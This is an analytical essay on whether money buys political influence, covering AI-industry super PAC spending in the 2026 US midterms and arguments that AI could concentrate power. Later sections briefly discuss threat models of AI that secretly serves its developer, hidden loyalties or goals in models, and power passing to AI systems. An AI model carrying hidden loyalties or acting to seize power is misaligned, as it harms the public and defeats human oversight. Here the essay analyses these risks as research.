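If influence were this profitable and money could buy it, companies should spend far more on politics than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in the 1970s, and it is still the sceptics' best argument. Kalla and Broockman put spending by American congressional campaigns in the 2012 election cycle at $3.7 billion, about as much as the federal government then spent every ten hours.

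Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, answer that campaign donations mostly aren't an attempt to buy policy. Their case has several parts:

- Most of the money comes from individuals and not from interest groups. People give more as their incomes rise, as they do with other things they enjoy, so donating looks more like taking part in politics than like investing.
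- Campaign spending hadn't risen as a share of national income over more than a century, and had probably fallen, although the government had grown enormously.
- Only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that donations buy legislators' votes.
- When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituents, they found little relationship between donations and votes.

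On this view, a company that gives money to a legislator gets very little for it, which raises the question of why it gives at all. The argument is strongest against the claim that legislators sell their votes. It would also explain why companies don't try to outspend each other, as equal bidders do in Ali's auction.

The sceptics' evidence has limits. Final votes come at the end of the process, so a study of them would miss someone who paid to keep a bill in committee. Donations are also only one kind of political spending, and lobbying may do more. Kalla and Broockman add that studies can find no effect where one exists, because donors may target doubtful legislators and legislators may favour people who might give in future. They say that counting only actual donations is like a police force studying only the robberies in which someone fired a gun.

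Low spending doesn't imply little influence in the formal models either. In Ali's auction under a unanimity rule, a patient player with a cost advantage wins nearly the whole prize and pays almost nothing. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, an agenda setter who can offer money for voters' districts never has to pay it. So low spending could mean either that money has little effect or that it is so powerful that its owners rarely need to spend it.

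If companies turned economic dominance into political influence, as a simple version of the feedback predicts, those with more market power should lobby more. Shahshahani and McCarty (2023) found no such link in the United States. Their result counts against the claim that concentrated markets automatically produce concentrated political influence. It is less informative about how much influence a dollar of lobbying buys, because a dominant company might need fewer lobbyists to get a hearing.

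Elections also limit the power of wealth. Gelman mentions Andrew Cuomo, who lost New York's recent mayoral election despite the support of many rich people. In Russia, the tycoons' money helped elect a president, but in a competitive election the other side can raise money too, and voters may dislike a candidate because of who funds the campaign.

### Measuring the whole loop

None of these studies measures both links in the same population and follows the feedback over time. The experiment on access to Congress ends when the meeting takes place. The studies of policy responsiveness compare opinions with laws but don't test whether the laws the affluent obtained made them richer. The estimates of returns to lobbying start with companies that already had the money to lobby.

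Akcigit and colleagues come closest to showing a feedback loop. Following the same firms over two decades, they show that leading firms are more likely to have political connections and that connections help firms grow. A feedback loop would produce both patterns, but a leading firm may be connected simply because it has more employees, some of whom happen to be politicians. To demonstrate the loop, researchers would have to show that the extra revenue from one lucky election leads a firm to acquire more connections, and that those connections bring it further gains.

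Researchers could use close elections for such a test, by comparing firms that gained by chance from a close result with firms that didn't and following their political spending and connections through several later elections. If the initial advantage grew, the feedback would be strong enough to concentrate power. If it faded, something would be pulling the firms back towards each other, as the tax does in Boghosian and colleagues' wealth model. A single estimate of the return to lobbying, however large, can't distinguish these two outcomes, because it doesn't measure how much of the gain the firm puts back into politics.

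## AI companies and political spending in the United States

The American AI industry began spending heavily on elections in 2025, while Congress and the states were still deciding how to regulate it. Much of the spending appears in public filings, so outsiders can follow the link between wealth and power almost as it happens. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to political groups that don't disclose their donors ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

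### Who gave the money

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. It says it wants a "national regulatory framework" for AI, which the news site NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, but its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. OpenAI says it stays out of the midterms, and the Brockmans give as individuals.

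Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded a rival network called Public First, which supports stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) says it has given that arm $40 million in total, on the condition that none of it be used to influence the election of any candidate. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for public education can free other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

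Meta concentrated on state elections, where a given sum goes further. It gave $45 million to a committee that can work in several states and $20 million to one for California (Freeman, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, 2026). In the summer of 2026 the two committees refunded $25 million of this money (The Daily Beast, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, 2026), and Meta didn't explain why.

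Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, gave more than all of these donors together. Primera Hora's *Elon Musk donó $515 millones en elecciones de medio término* reports that he gave $515 million to support Republicans. He also owns car and rocket businesses that depend on government decisions, so it would be misleading to count all of his donations as AI money.

### The race in New York's 12th district

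Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers that the governor signed in December 2025. He was also running for Congress in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the seat.

In November 2025 Leading the Future made Alex Bores its first target, though he wasn't close to being the frontrunner at the time (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). The likely purpose was to warn other politicians. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* compares the plan with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. If such a warning works, most of the benefit comes from politicians the group never has to attack, and that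 benefit wouldn't appear in spending records.

Leading the Future's ads criticised Bores for having worked at the software company Palantir, taking donations from its employees and accepting help from rival super PACs. The group apparently didn't expect Democratic voters to oppose him for writing an AI safety law.

Leading the Future's attack on Bores brought in money for him. The group spent more than $8 million against him, while super PACs that favour AI regulation spent more than $19 million to support him, including over $13 million from the Public First network. Much of this arrived late in the race. Micah Lasher, the eventual winner, also had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put in at least $10 million. The two sides therefore spent almost the same amount, about $19 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against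 Bores.

On 23 June 2026 Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to 35 percent for Bores. It's hard to tell whether the AI money made a difference. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance of winning and Lasher 61 percent. On the day before the vote they gave them 31 and 68 percent, and the polls had narrowed too. Bores probably gained some ground from the publicity of being the industry's target, but the decline of the other candidates would have had a similar effect.

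The victory did little for Leading the Future's policy goals. Lasher supports a national moratorium on building data centres, and promised in the victory speech not to take cues from either of the two AI companies. The group's donors then began to leave. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and the investor Ron Conway announced in October that he wouldn't donate again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

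### The attempt to override state AI laws

Many AI companies would rather follow one national set of rules than fifty state ones. A federal law could override the state laws, but only Congress can pass one (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026).

| Date | Proposal | Proposer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Deny some federal broadband money to states that regulate AI heavily, as part of the budget bill | Senator Ted Cruz | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
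| December 2025 | Block state AI laws through the annual defence bill | Republicans in Congress, with President Trump's support | Republican leaders dropped it |
| December 2025 | Executive order to sue states over their AI laws and withhold broadband money | Trump | Signed, but it can't override state law |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI, with independent audits and fines for the largest developers | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Not passed, and Trahan is rewriting it |
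| July 2026 | Policy statement that federal rules displace some conflicting state laws | Federal Trade Commission | Out for comment |

The first two proposers seemed to be in a strong position because Cruz chaired the Senate committee responsible for technology, their party controlled both houses, and both bills had to pass in some form. In Ali and colleagues' model, bundling an unpopular measure with a popular one helps the agenda setter, but voters can only accept or reject the whole package, whereas senators could vote to remove Cruz's provision and keep the rest. The defence bill attempt failed because Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

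The industry came closer to getting what it wanted in Colorado, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mostly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The timing suggests that the suits put pressure on the state, although it may have had other reasons to change the law.

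The June draft would have let states regulate how people use AI, but not how companies build it. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

Leading the Future backed Obernolte in a primary held two days before the draft came out, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). This does not show that the group bought the draft, which was 269 pages long and must have been under way before the primary. Leading the Future said it supported Obernolte because of his existing work on AI.

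The midterms moved the agenda further from what Leading the Future wanted. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's new version of the bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would still have to win over four Republicans, and the president could veto the result. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out the 60-vote requirement after the election. The requirement makes it hard both to impose federal rules on AI companies and to take away the states' power to impose their own. States can already regulate AI, so a company that wants no regulation at all can't get it only by blocking bills in Washington.

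### The midterm results

The table shows the results of the candidates backed by the two AI networks and by Musk. The networks' counts come from NDTV Profit and date from just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Musk's count comes from Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) and covers only candidates who received at least $100,000 in support.

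| Donor or network | Money | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million spent | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | over $63 million spent | 17 | 10 |
| Elon Musk | $515 million given | 40 | 2 |

Leading the Future has the best record, with 85 percent of its candidates elected, but many of them were running in safe seats, so the figure is weak evidence of its influence on the results. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future supported, for example, a clear frontrunner for the Senate in Oklahoma. A group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to do this, because a safe incumbent may remember the support.

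Leading the Future's candidates mostly lost in the contested races. Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who each had more than $500,000 in support, also lost.

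These defeats don't show that the money had no effect or that voters punished the candidates for taking it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million.

Money is more likely to have changed the result in a close primary, where voters can't rely on party labels. The most likely example is Representative Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee, who beat Nida Allam by just over 1,000 votes. If a little over 500 voters had switched sides, about one for every $3,000 the committee spent, Foushee would have lost. The Intercept's *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections*, a fundraising appeal, claims that AI money "almost surely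 decided the race". That is plausible, but in a race this close, almost anything that helped Foushee could be called decisive.

Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has promised to regulate chatbots. So the clearest case in which AI money may have put someone in Congress involves the side that wants more AI regulation.

Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their support afterwards. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

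### Rivals, voters and states

The AI industry is politically divided. In the Bores race, the president of OpenAI and people associated with Anthropic funded opposite sides, and each side has commercial interests as well as opinions about safety. Because of this competition, a candidate whom one group of very rich donors wanted to defeat could raise more money than before.

However, donors compete only on questions where they disagree. Public First wants more transparency from developers, tighter controls on chip exports and no override of state laws. Leading the Future wants lighter rules and more data centres. Lasher and many voters want a moratorium on data centres, but neither network includes one in its stated aims.

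Public opinion has been a stronger check so far. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By election day two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money (NDTV Profit).

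Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected to the administration's attack on state AI laws, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. More legal challenges seem likely, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the midterms and gained the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas.

The industry's model for punishing opponents looks weaker than it did. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, but he ran again in 2026 and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. In Jeon's model of bargaining with equal votes, a player who loses everything never gets another chance to propose, whereas a defeated politician can run again at the next election.

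A bad election can discourage these donors, but they can also come back, because they can afford to lose many times. By mid-October Musk had given $474 million, about 0.05 percent of his estimated wealth, according to Scripps News' *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* (2026). Musk says he would spend less if he could do it again. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

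### Whether influence has made the companies richer

Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry's early donations to Trump brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. Even if that's right, it shows only that the companies' money gave them influence. To show that this influence made them richer, researchers would have to find a decision that the companies obtained through it, and then show that the decision raised their profits or market value.

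The rise in the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, to close to $1 trillion each, isn't enough evidence that political influence made them richer. It happened while Congress repeatedly failed to pass the override that much of the industry wanted, and demand for their products is a simpler explanation.

The gains from a favourable law could still be very large compared with the cost of seeking one. A policy that raised the combined value of those two companies by one hundredth of a percent would be worth about $200 million, more than the $180 million that Campaign Legal Center counted. So the failures of 2025 and 2026 don't necessarily mean the spending was irrational. A small increase in the chance of success might pay for it, as in Kang's study of energy lobbying.

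Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, probably did influence a government decision. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments, according to Lau and colleagues. Members of both parties now want stricter export controls. The approval could have been worth a great deal, but there is no sign yet that it brought in any revenue.

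The day after Musk's losses in the Texas election, SpaceX shares fell by 3.8 percent and Tesla shares by 3.3 percent, although the wider market rose. The governor's office there had overseen more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for Musk's companies, and the new governor had campaigned against such generous subsidies. Investors may have thought that Musk's political connections had become less valuable. But Democrats won Congress in the same election, and some had promised to investigate Musk's businesses, so the fall can't be confidently attributed to the Texas result. The fall also doesn't show that donations secured the incentives, since a state that wants a factory might offer the same terms to a company that donated nothing.

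Better evidence would need a comparison, such as the one Akcigit and colleagues made between narrow winners and losers. That method requires enough close races, which is difficult here because the AI networks have spent so little on contested seats. The next best option may be to study sudden changes in policy. Colorado's new law, for example, should have raised the value of companies that the old law would have burdened, relative to similar companies that the old law would not have affected. If it did, researchers would still have to check whether the companies that benefited spent more on politics in 2028 than the others did.

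## The argument for studying AI as a risk of concentrated power

AI companies have spent money on elections, as any rich industry can, but some researchers worry more about what AI itself could do to the distribution of power. Rich and powerful people have always needed many others to work and fight for them, and these researchers think AI could end that need. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), make the argument in detail.

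### From automation to political power

The argument has four steps:

1. AI does more of the work that people now do for pay, so more income goes to the owners of capital, such as data centres, robots and companies.
2. Governments, companies and armies need fewer people, so fewer people can stop a decision by refusing to go along with it.
3. The few who control the best AI use it, or the money it earns, to take over institutions or get around them.
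4. Everyone else finds this hard to reverse, because strikes and protests no longer cost the rulers much.

Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues infer that the economy serves ordinary people largely because they have money to spend, and that they have it mainly because their work is useful. They argue that governments offered schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They give the rentier state as an example of a government that needs its citizens less. It lives on oil or similar income, which it can use to keep the elite and the army loyal. But the analogy may exaggerate the danger to established democracies, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one.

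The second step depends on how many people a large project needs. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Workers like these can quit, leak or object, but an AI workforce that reliably obeyed its owners would not.

80,000 Hours describes three routes from there to political power:

- Power grabs: someone could seize a government with military AI that obeys one official instead of the law, that secretly serves its developer, or that an attacker has hacked.
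- Economic forces: a country or company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI could outgrow the rest of the world. AI companies could also come to pay most of a government's taxes, which would weaken its reasons to care about voters.
- Epistemic interference: people could come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies behind them, or events could move too fast for most people to follow.

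These could also reinforce each other, and the experts 80,000 Hours spoke to disagree about which matters most. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth from AI to shape policy and public opinion, and then to grow richer from the results.

AI might also make the outcome permanent. In the version of Jeon's bargaining game where everyone keeps at least a 1 percent chance of proposing, a tyrant's reign lasts about fifty years on average. Real societies get such chances from strikes, uprisings and the deaths of rulers. 80,000 Hours argues that people would have no valuable labour left to withhold, and that AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death. If so, the chance of a tyrant losing power could fall close to zero.

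Forecasts of when AI could replace most workers are inconsistent. Leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but in the same survey they didn't expect it to automate all human occupations until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers seem to depend heavily on the wording.

### Capital that needs no workers

How far automation shifts income to capital depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and labour the rest, and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25 percent, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If the elasticity is 2, capital's share rises to 49 percent.

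The evidence on the past favours the lower figure. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, reports that most estimates are well below one. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found the same pattern for the United States. Both therefore reject the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, in the past, capital accumulation by the rich kept widening inequality. But Trammell expects Piketty to be right about a future in which robots and AI can do all the work. Past estimates can't test that prediction, because they come from economies that needed workers.

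In the United States, the Gini coefficient of inequality is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell suggests that under full automation the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

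Small differences in saving or returns would then accumulate. If a family owns 1 percent of all wealth and its fortune grows 2 percent a year relative to everyone else's, it will own half of all wealth after about 230 years. At 10 percent, it would take about 48 years. In the past, higher wages and lower returns on capital worked against this process, but they wouldn't if capital no longer needed workers.

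Workers might still earn more than they do now. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) points out that a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth more. Suppose that without AI, output per person would grow 2 percent a year for ten years, with labour receiving 60 percent. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, labour would earn just as much at the end of the decade with a share of 28 percent. This is a good reply to the claim that automation must make workers poor, but not to the argument about power. Someone whose income has doubled while the owners of AI have become a hundred times richer can afford more, but will probably have less influence over what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

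### Cheaper persuasion

Theorists often describe power as having three "faces", which *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) summarises. One person can get another to do something they wouldn't otherwise do, keep a question from coming up for debate, or shape what others want. Agenda power is mostly the second. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models the third and asks what a ruling elite would do if AI made public opinion cheap to change.

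In the model, the elite needs the support of at least half the public to carry out one of two policies. The policy it prefers changes at random from year to year. The elite can spend money to shift public opinion, and the cost grows faster than the size of the shift. Suppose getting its way is worth $100 a year to the elite, a shift of 10 percentage points costs $25, and a shift of 20 points costs $100. If the elite cared only about the current year, it would pay for a shift of at most 20 points.

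An elite that looks ahead has a reason to divide the public, even if that means weakening support for a policy it currently favours. Suppose 65 percent of people support the policy the elite wants this year, and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year, which is the final year. If it does nothing now, it may have to pay $56 next year to win over the 15 points of support it lacks. If it spends about $5 now to lower support to 60 percent, it may have to pay only $27 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, spending now cuts the total expected cost from $25 to about $17.

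Kunievsky proves that, in a model with no final year, public opinion never moves further from an even split, and the elite can keep it evenly split forever once it gets there. From then on the elite gets whichever policy it wants while spending almost nothing. To a pollster this would look like a competitive democracy. The cheaper persuasion is, the sooner opinion reaches an even split.

Competition between two elites can work the other way. Suppose elites A and B take turns in power and always want opposite policies. A governs this year and B next year, and 65 percent of people support what A wants now. If A does nothing, B can always get its way next year. If A spends about $6 to raise support to 70 percent, reversing the majority would cost B the full $100, so B doesn't try. A then has an even chance of getting the policy it wants next year. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

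This protection depends on persuasion being expensive. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, A would need 90 percent support to stop B from reversing public opinion, which would cost $39 to reach. If it cost less than 16 percent as much, B could reverse even unanimous opinion. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, two elites keep opinion close to consensus in many cases when persuasion is expensive, but push it towards an even split when persuasion is cheap.

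The model starts with elites who already govern, so it can't explain how anyone gains power. It also assumes that AI lowers the cost of changing opinion on a national scale. Kunievsky cites experiments on persuasion by language models, but a message that changes a participant's answer in an experiment may have much less effect when opponents are sending messages too.

### What AI might change in the formal models

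Most of the argument's claims about AI correspond to a change in one of five quantities.

| Quantity | How AI might change it | Effect in the models | Argued or measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of gaining power | Cheaper persuasion, lobbying and surveillance | Helps equality if everyone's costs fall, helps the leader if only the leader's do | Argued |
| How reliably power wins | Machines replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders | Makes both balance and dictatorship harder to upset | Argued |
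| Number of serious players | A few companies or states control the best AI | Makes balance easier among those few, but leaves everyone else out | Market shares measured, political power argued |
| Worth of a vote | Governments need citizens less, and more voters have nothing to lose | Makes votes cheaper for whoever proposes | Argued, mostly by analogy with oil states |
| Reinvestment of winnings | Capital can grow without workers | Lets an early lead keep growing | Past measured, and it points the other way; future argued |

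In Papazyan's model, larger groups can stay equal if power becomes cheaper for everyone to maintain. But if there are only two players, power has no upper limit, and AI lowers the cost for just one of them, that player ends up dominant even if they started equal. A little more power is always worth the same to both, so the player with lower costs keeps investing after the other no longer finds it worthwhile. Who gets access to the best AI may therefore matter more than how much AI lowers the average cost of influence.

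Papazyan's parameter λ measures how much power matters in a conflict. In a group of five, a dictator wins 92 percent of conflicts when λ is 4 and 96 percent when it is 8, which halves the outsiders' chance of winning. An army that never disobeys would probably raise λ.

The best available numbers on the players are about markets. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. Three rivals are few enough to stay balanced in Papazyan's model, but for everyone else that would be an oligarchy. We also can't tell from market share whether a company could win a political conflict with a government.

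In Jeon's game with equal votes, a tyrant wins with the support of a player who has no share to lose. People who lost their wages to automation and received nothing in return would be in that position. A guaranteed income would give them something to lose, but only if whoever controls the agenda couldn't easily take it away.

Winners in Papazyan's model consume their prize, but owners of self-reproducing capital could reinvest theirs to get further ahead. If money buys power, Trammell's argument about saving would then apply to power as well.

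### Other ways of looking at the same risk

Suppose government ministries rely on a company's AI to draft their laws. The AI does exactly what its owners want, costs customers little and raises most people's incomes. A researcher who studies misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, would find nothing wrong. Income statistics might improve, and a competition authority that looked mainly at prices might not object. Someone who studied the concentration of power would ask who chooses what goes into the drafts and who could stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats concentration as a risk even when the technology behaves as its operators intend.

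Each of the other approaches also covers something that this one misses.

Research on misaligned AI covers the possibility that no human ends up in control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that power could pass to AI systems at the expense of all humans, including the owners. Even a would-be dictator who hands an army to AI has to trust that AI. The two risks overlap, because a technique that hides a company's loyalties in a model could also help hide the model's own goals. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends auditing models' objectives to protect against both. But the remedies can conflict. A single developer without competitors would have less reason to rush and neglect safety, but would hold more power than any of several rivals.

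Research on income inequality draws on decades of tax and survey data, and it covers hardship unrelated to who governs. Experts often treat inequality and concentrated power together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, puts power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits in a single category. One expert cited the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 index as evidence, but that share measures wealth, not political power.

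Competition economists can find bottlenecks that are hard to see from the political side. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, found that concentration rises from the models towards the raw materials. At the raw-materials end, the holder of a near-monopoly is often a country that refines a material and uses export licences to exert power. Governments also already have tools under competition law. However, a market with several strong competitors can look healthy even if all of them want the same thing from the government.

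### Rival companies and states

Today no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Competitors may catch up with whoever leads in AI, and customers may be able to choose among many good models. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites work in which Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that AI isn't a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could.

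This is a strong objection to forecasts of a single winner but a weaker one to the claim about labour, because income could move from workers to owners even if a hundred companies competed to provide the AI. Rivals also check each other only where their interests differ, as with the two AI networks in the American midterms.

Rapid growth can hurt the owners of old wealth too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their initial advantage. Trammell replies that such turnover depends on human founders, who keep part of what they create. If AI systems founded the new companies, the gains would go to whoever owned the AI. That seems right for full automation, but until then new founders may keep displacing the old rich.

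The objection is weakest if automating AI research gives one developer a lead that keeps growing. 80,000 Hours accepts that this might not happen, or might end soon enough for others to catch up.

### Whether one kind of power brings the others

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. They are partly independent. A senior official at a security agency may have great political power without being rich or famous, and Russia's oligarchs had money and newspapers but couldn't stop a president from arresting them. A company that dominated AI might be unable to command an army or win an election. 80,000 Hours similarly concedes that seizing even the most powerful government would fall well short of controlling all the world's important decisions.

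Those who worry about AI can reply that the four sources have been separate partly because each needs different people. Generals need soldiers, companies need workers, and rulers need officials. If AI replaced these people, one owner could supply the labour for all four. Kulveit and colleagues add that the connections between the economy, the state and culture don't inherently favour human interests. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

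The reply shows how the separation could break down, but not how far it would. Governments that buy AI can use several suppliers, and supplying an army with software doesn't give a company command of it. Data on how often control over one source of power has led to control over another would help. Kim and colleagues warn against measuring power as a single number or as money. They propose an index with several dimensions, but so far they have developed only its concepts and a plan for gathering expert advice.

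### Redistribution by voters

*How to Count AIs* points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If most people lose from automation, they could vote to tax the winners. Trammell thinks such taxes should become easier to impose as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. People also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

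The main practical problem with taxing capital is that it can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its taxes, puts all new investment in the other. With a 5 percent return, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. With a 100 percent return, which is conceivable if robots build robots, this would take about seven months. Trammell concludes that taxing capital would need much better international cooperation, although he admits that full automation would probably make cooperation harder.

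It is also unclear how strongly voters would respond. *What is Work For?* (2026), using survey data mainly from Britain, found that workers who were more convinced that AI would replace their job were more in favour of redistribution, but only in some groups. Among workers who valued community, those who were one standard deviation more convinced were 0.12 standard deviations more in favour of redistribution. This is a small difference and only a correlation. Most of these people still had jobs, so they might react much more strongly to losing one. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) found that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, which may be one reason public opinion remains unsettled.

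Voters may also have to choose among proposals that others have written. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, OpenAI and Anthropic have published policy plans for an economy transformed by AI, including public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and a modernised tax system. The plans may be generous, and governments can ignore them. But in the Baron-Ferejohn model, a proposer only has to offer voters what they expect to get by refusing. People who have already lost their incomes would accept much less than people who still have them, so the timing of such a bargain could matter as much as its content.

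Even successful redistribution might shift power to the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most people lived on state payments, the state would gain economic leverage over them just as it stopped depending on their taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for several stages of automation, and Trammell prefers those that spread ownership of capital, such as a tax on large inheritances that pays for small ones. A citizen who owns shares is harder to cut off than one who receives a monthly payment, although a government that no longer needed its citizens could take the shares too.

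80,000 Hours also warns that more government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power, but easier for officials. Research on the risk could also give ideas to people who want power, or lead rivals to act first out of fear. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the most pressing problems in the world, but partly for these reasons it advises most people to keep the problem in mind for now instead of working on it directly. It knows of only a few dozen people working on it.

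### How much the term predicts

"Concentration of power" is such a broad idea that it could seem to explain almost any outcome. It can refer to a coup, a monopoly, a rich donor or a slow loss of influence by everyone. If a few companies developed all the best models while thousands of others sold services based on them, the AI industry would be concentrated in one sense and competitive in another.

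*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for the enduring and severe disempowerment of most people in the world. This excludes ordinary lobbying and even most dictatorships, but it also makes a claim of extreme concentration hard to test, because nobody could confirm the outcome until it was too late to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a more useful standard, under which concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. An account of one also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

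*Gradual Disempowerment* describes mechanisms for both but gives no probabilities or dates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This assumption matters because war, regulation or a shortage of chips could interrupt progress, and a society that noticed the early effects might respond.

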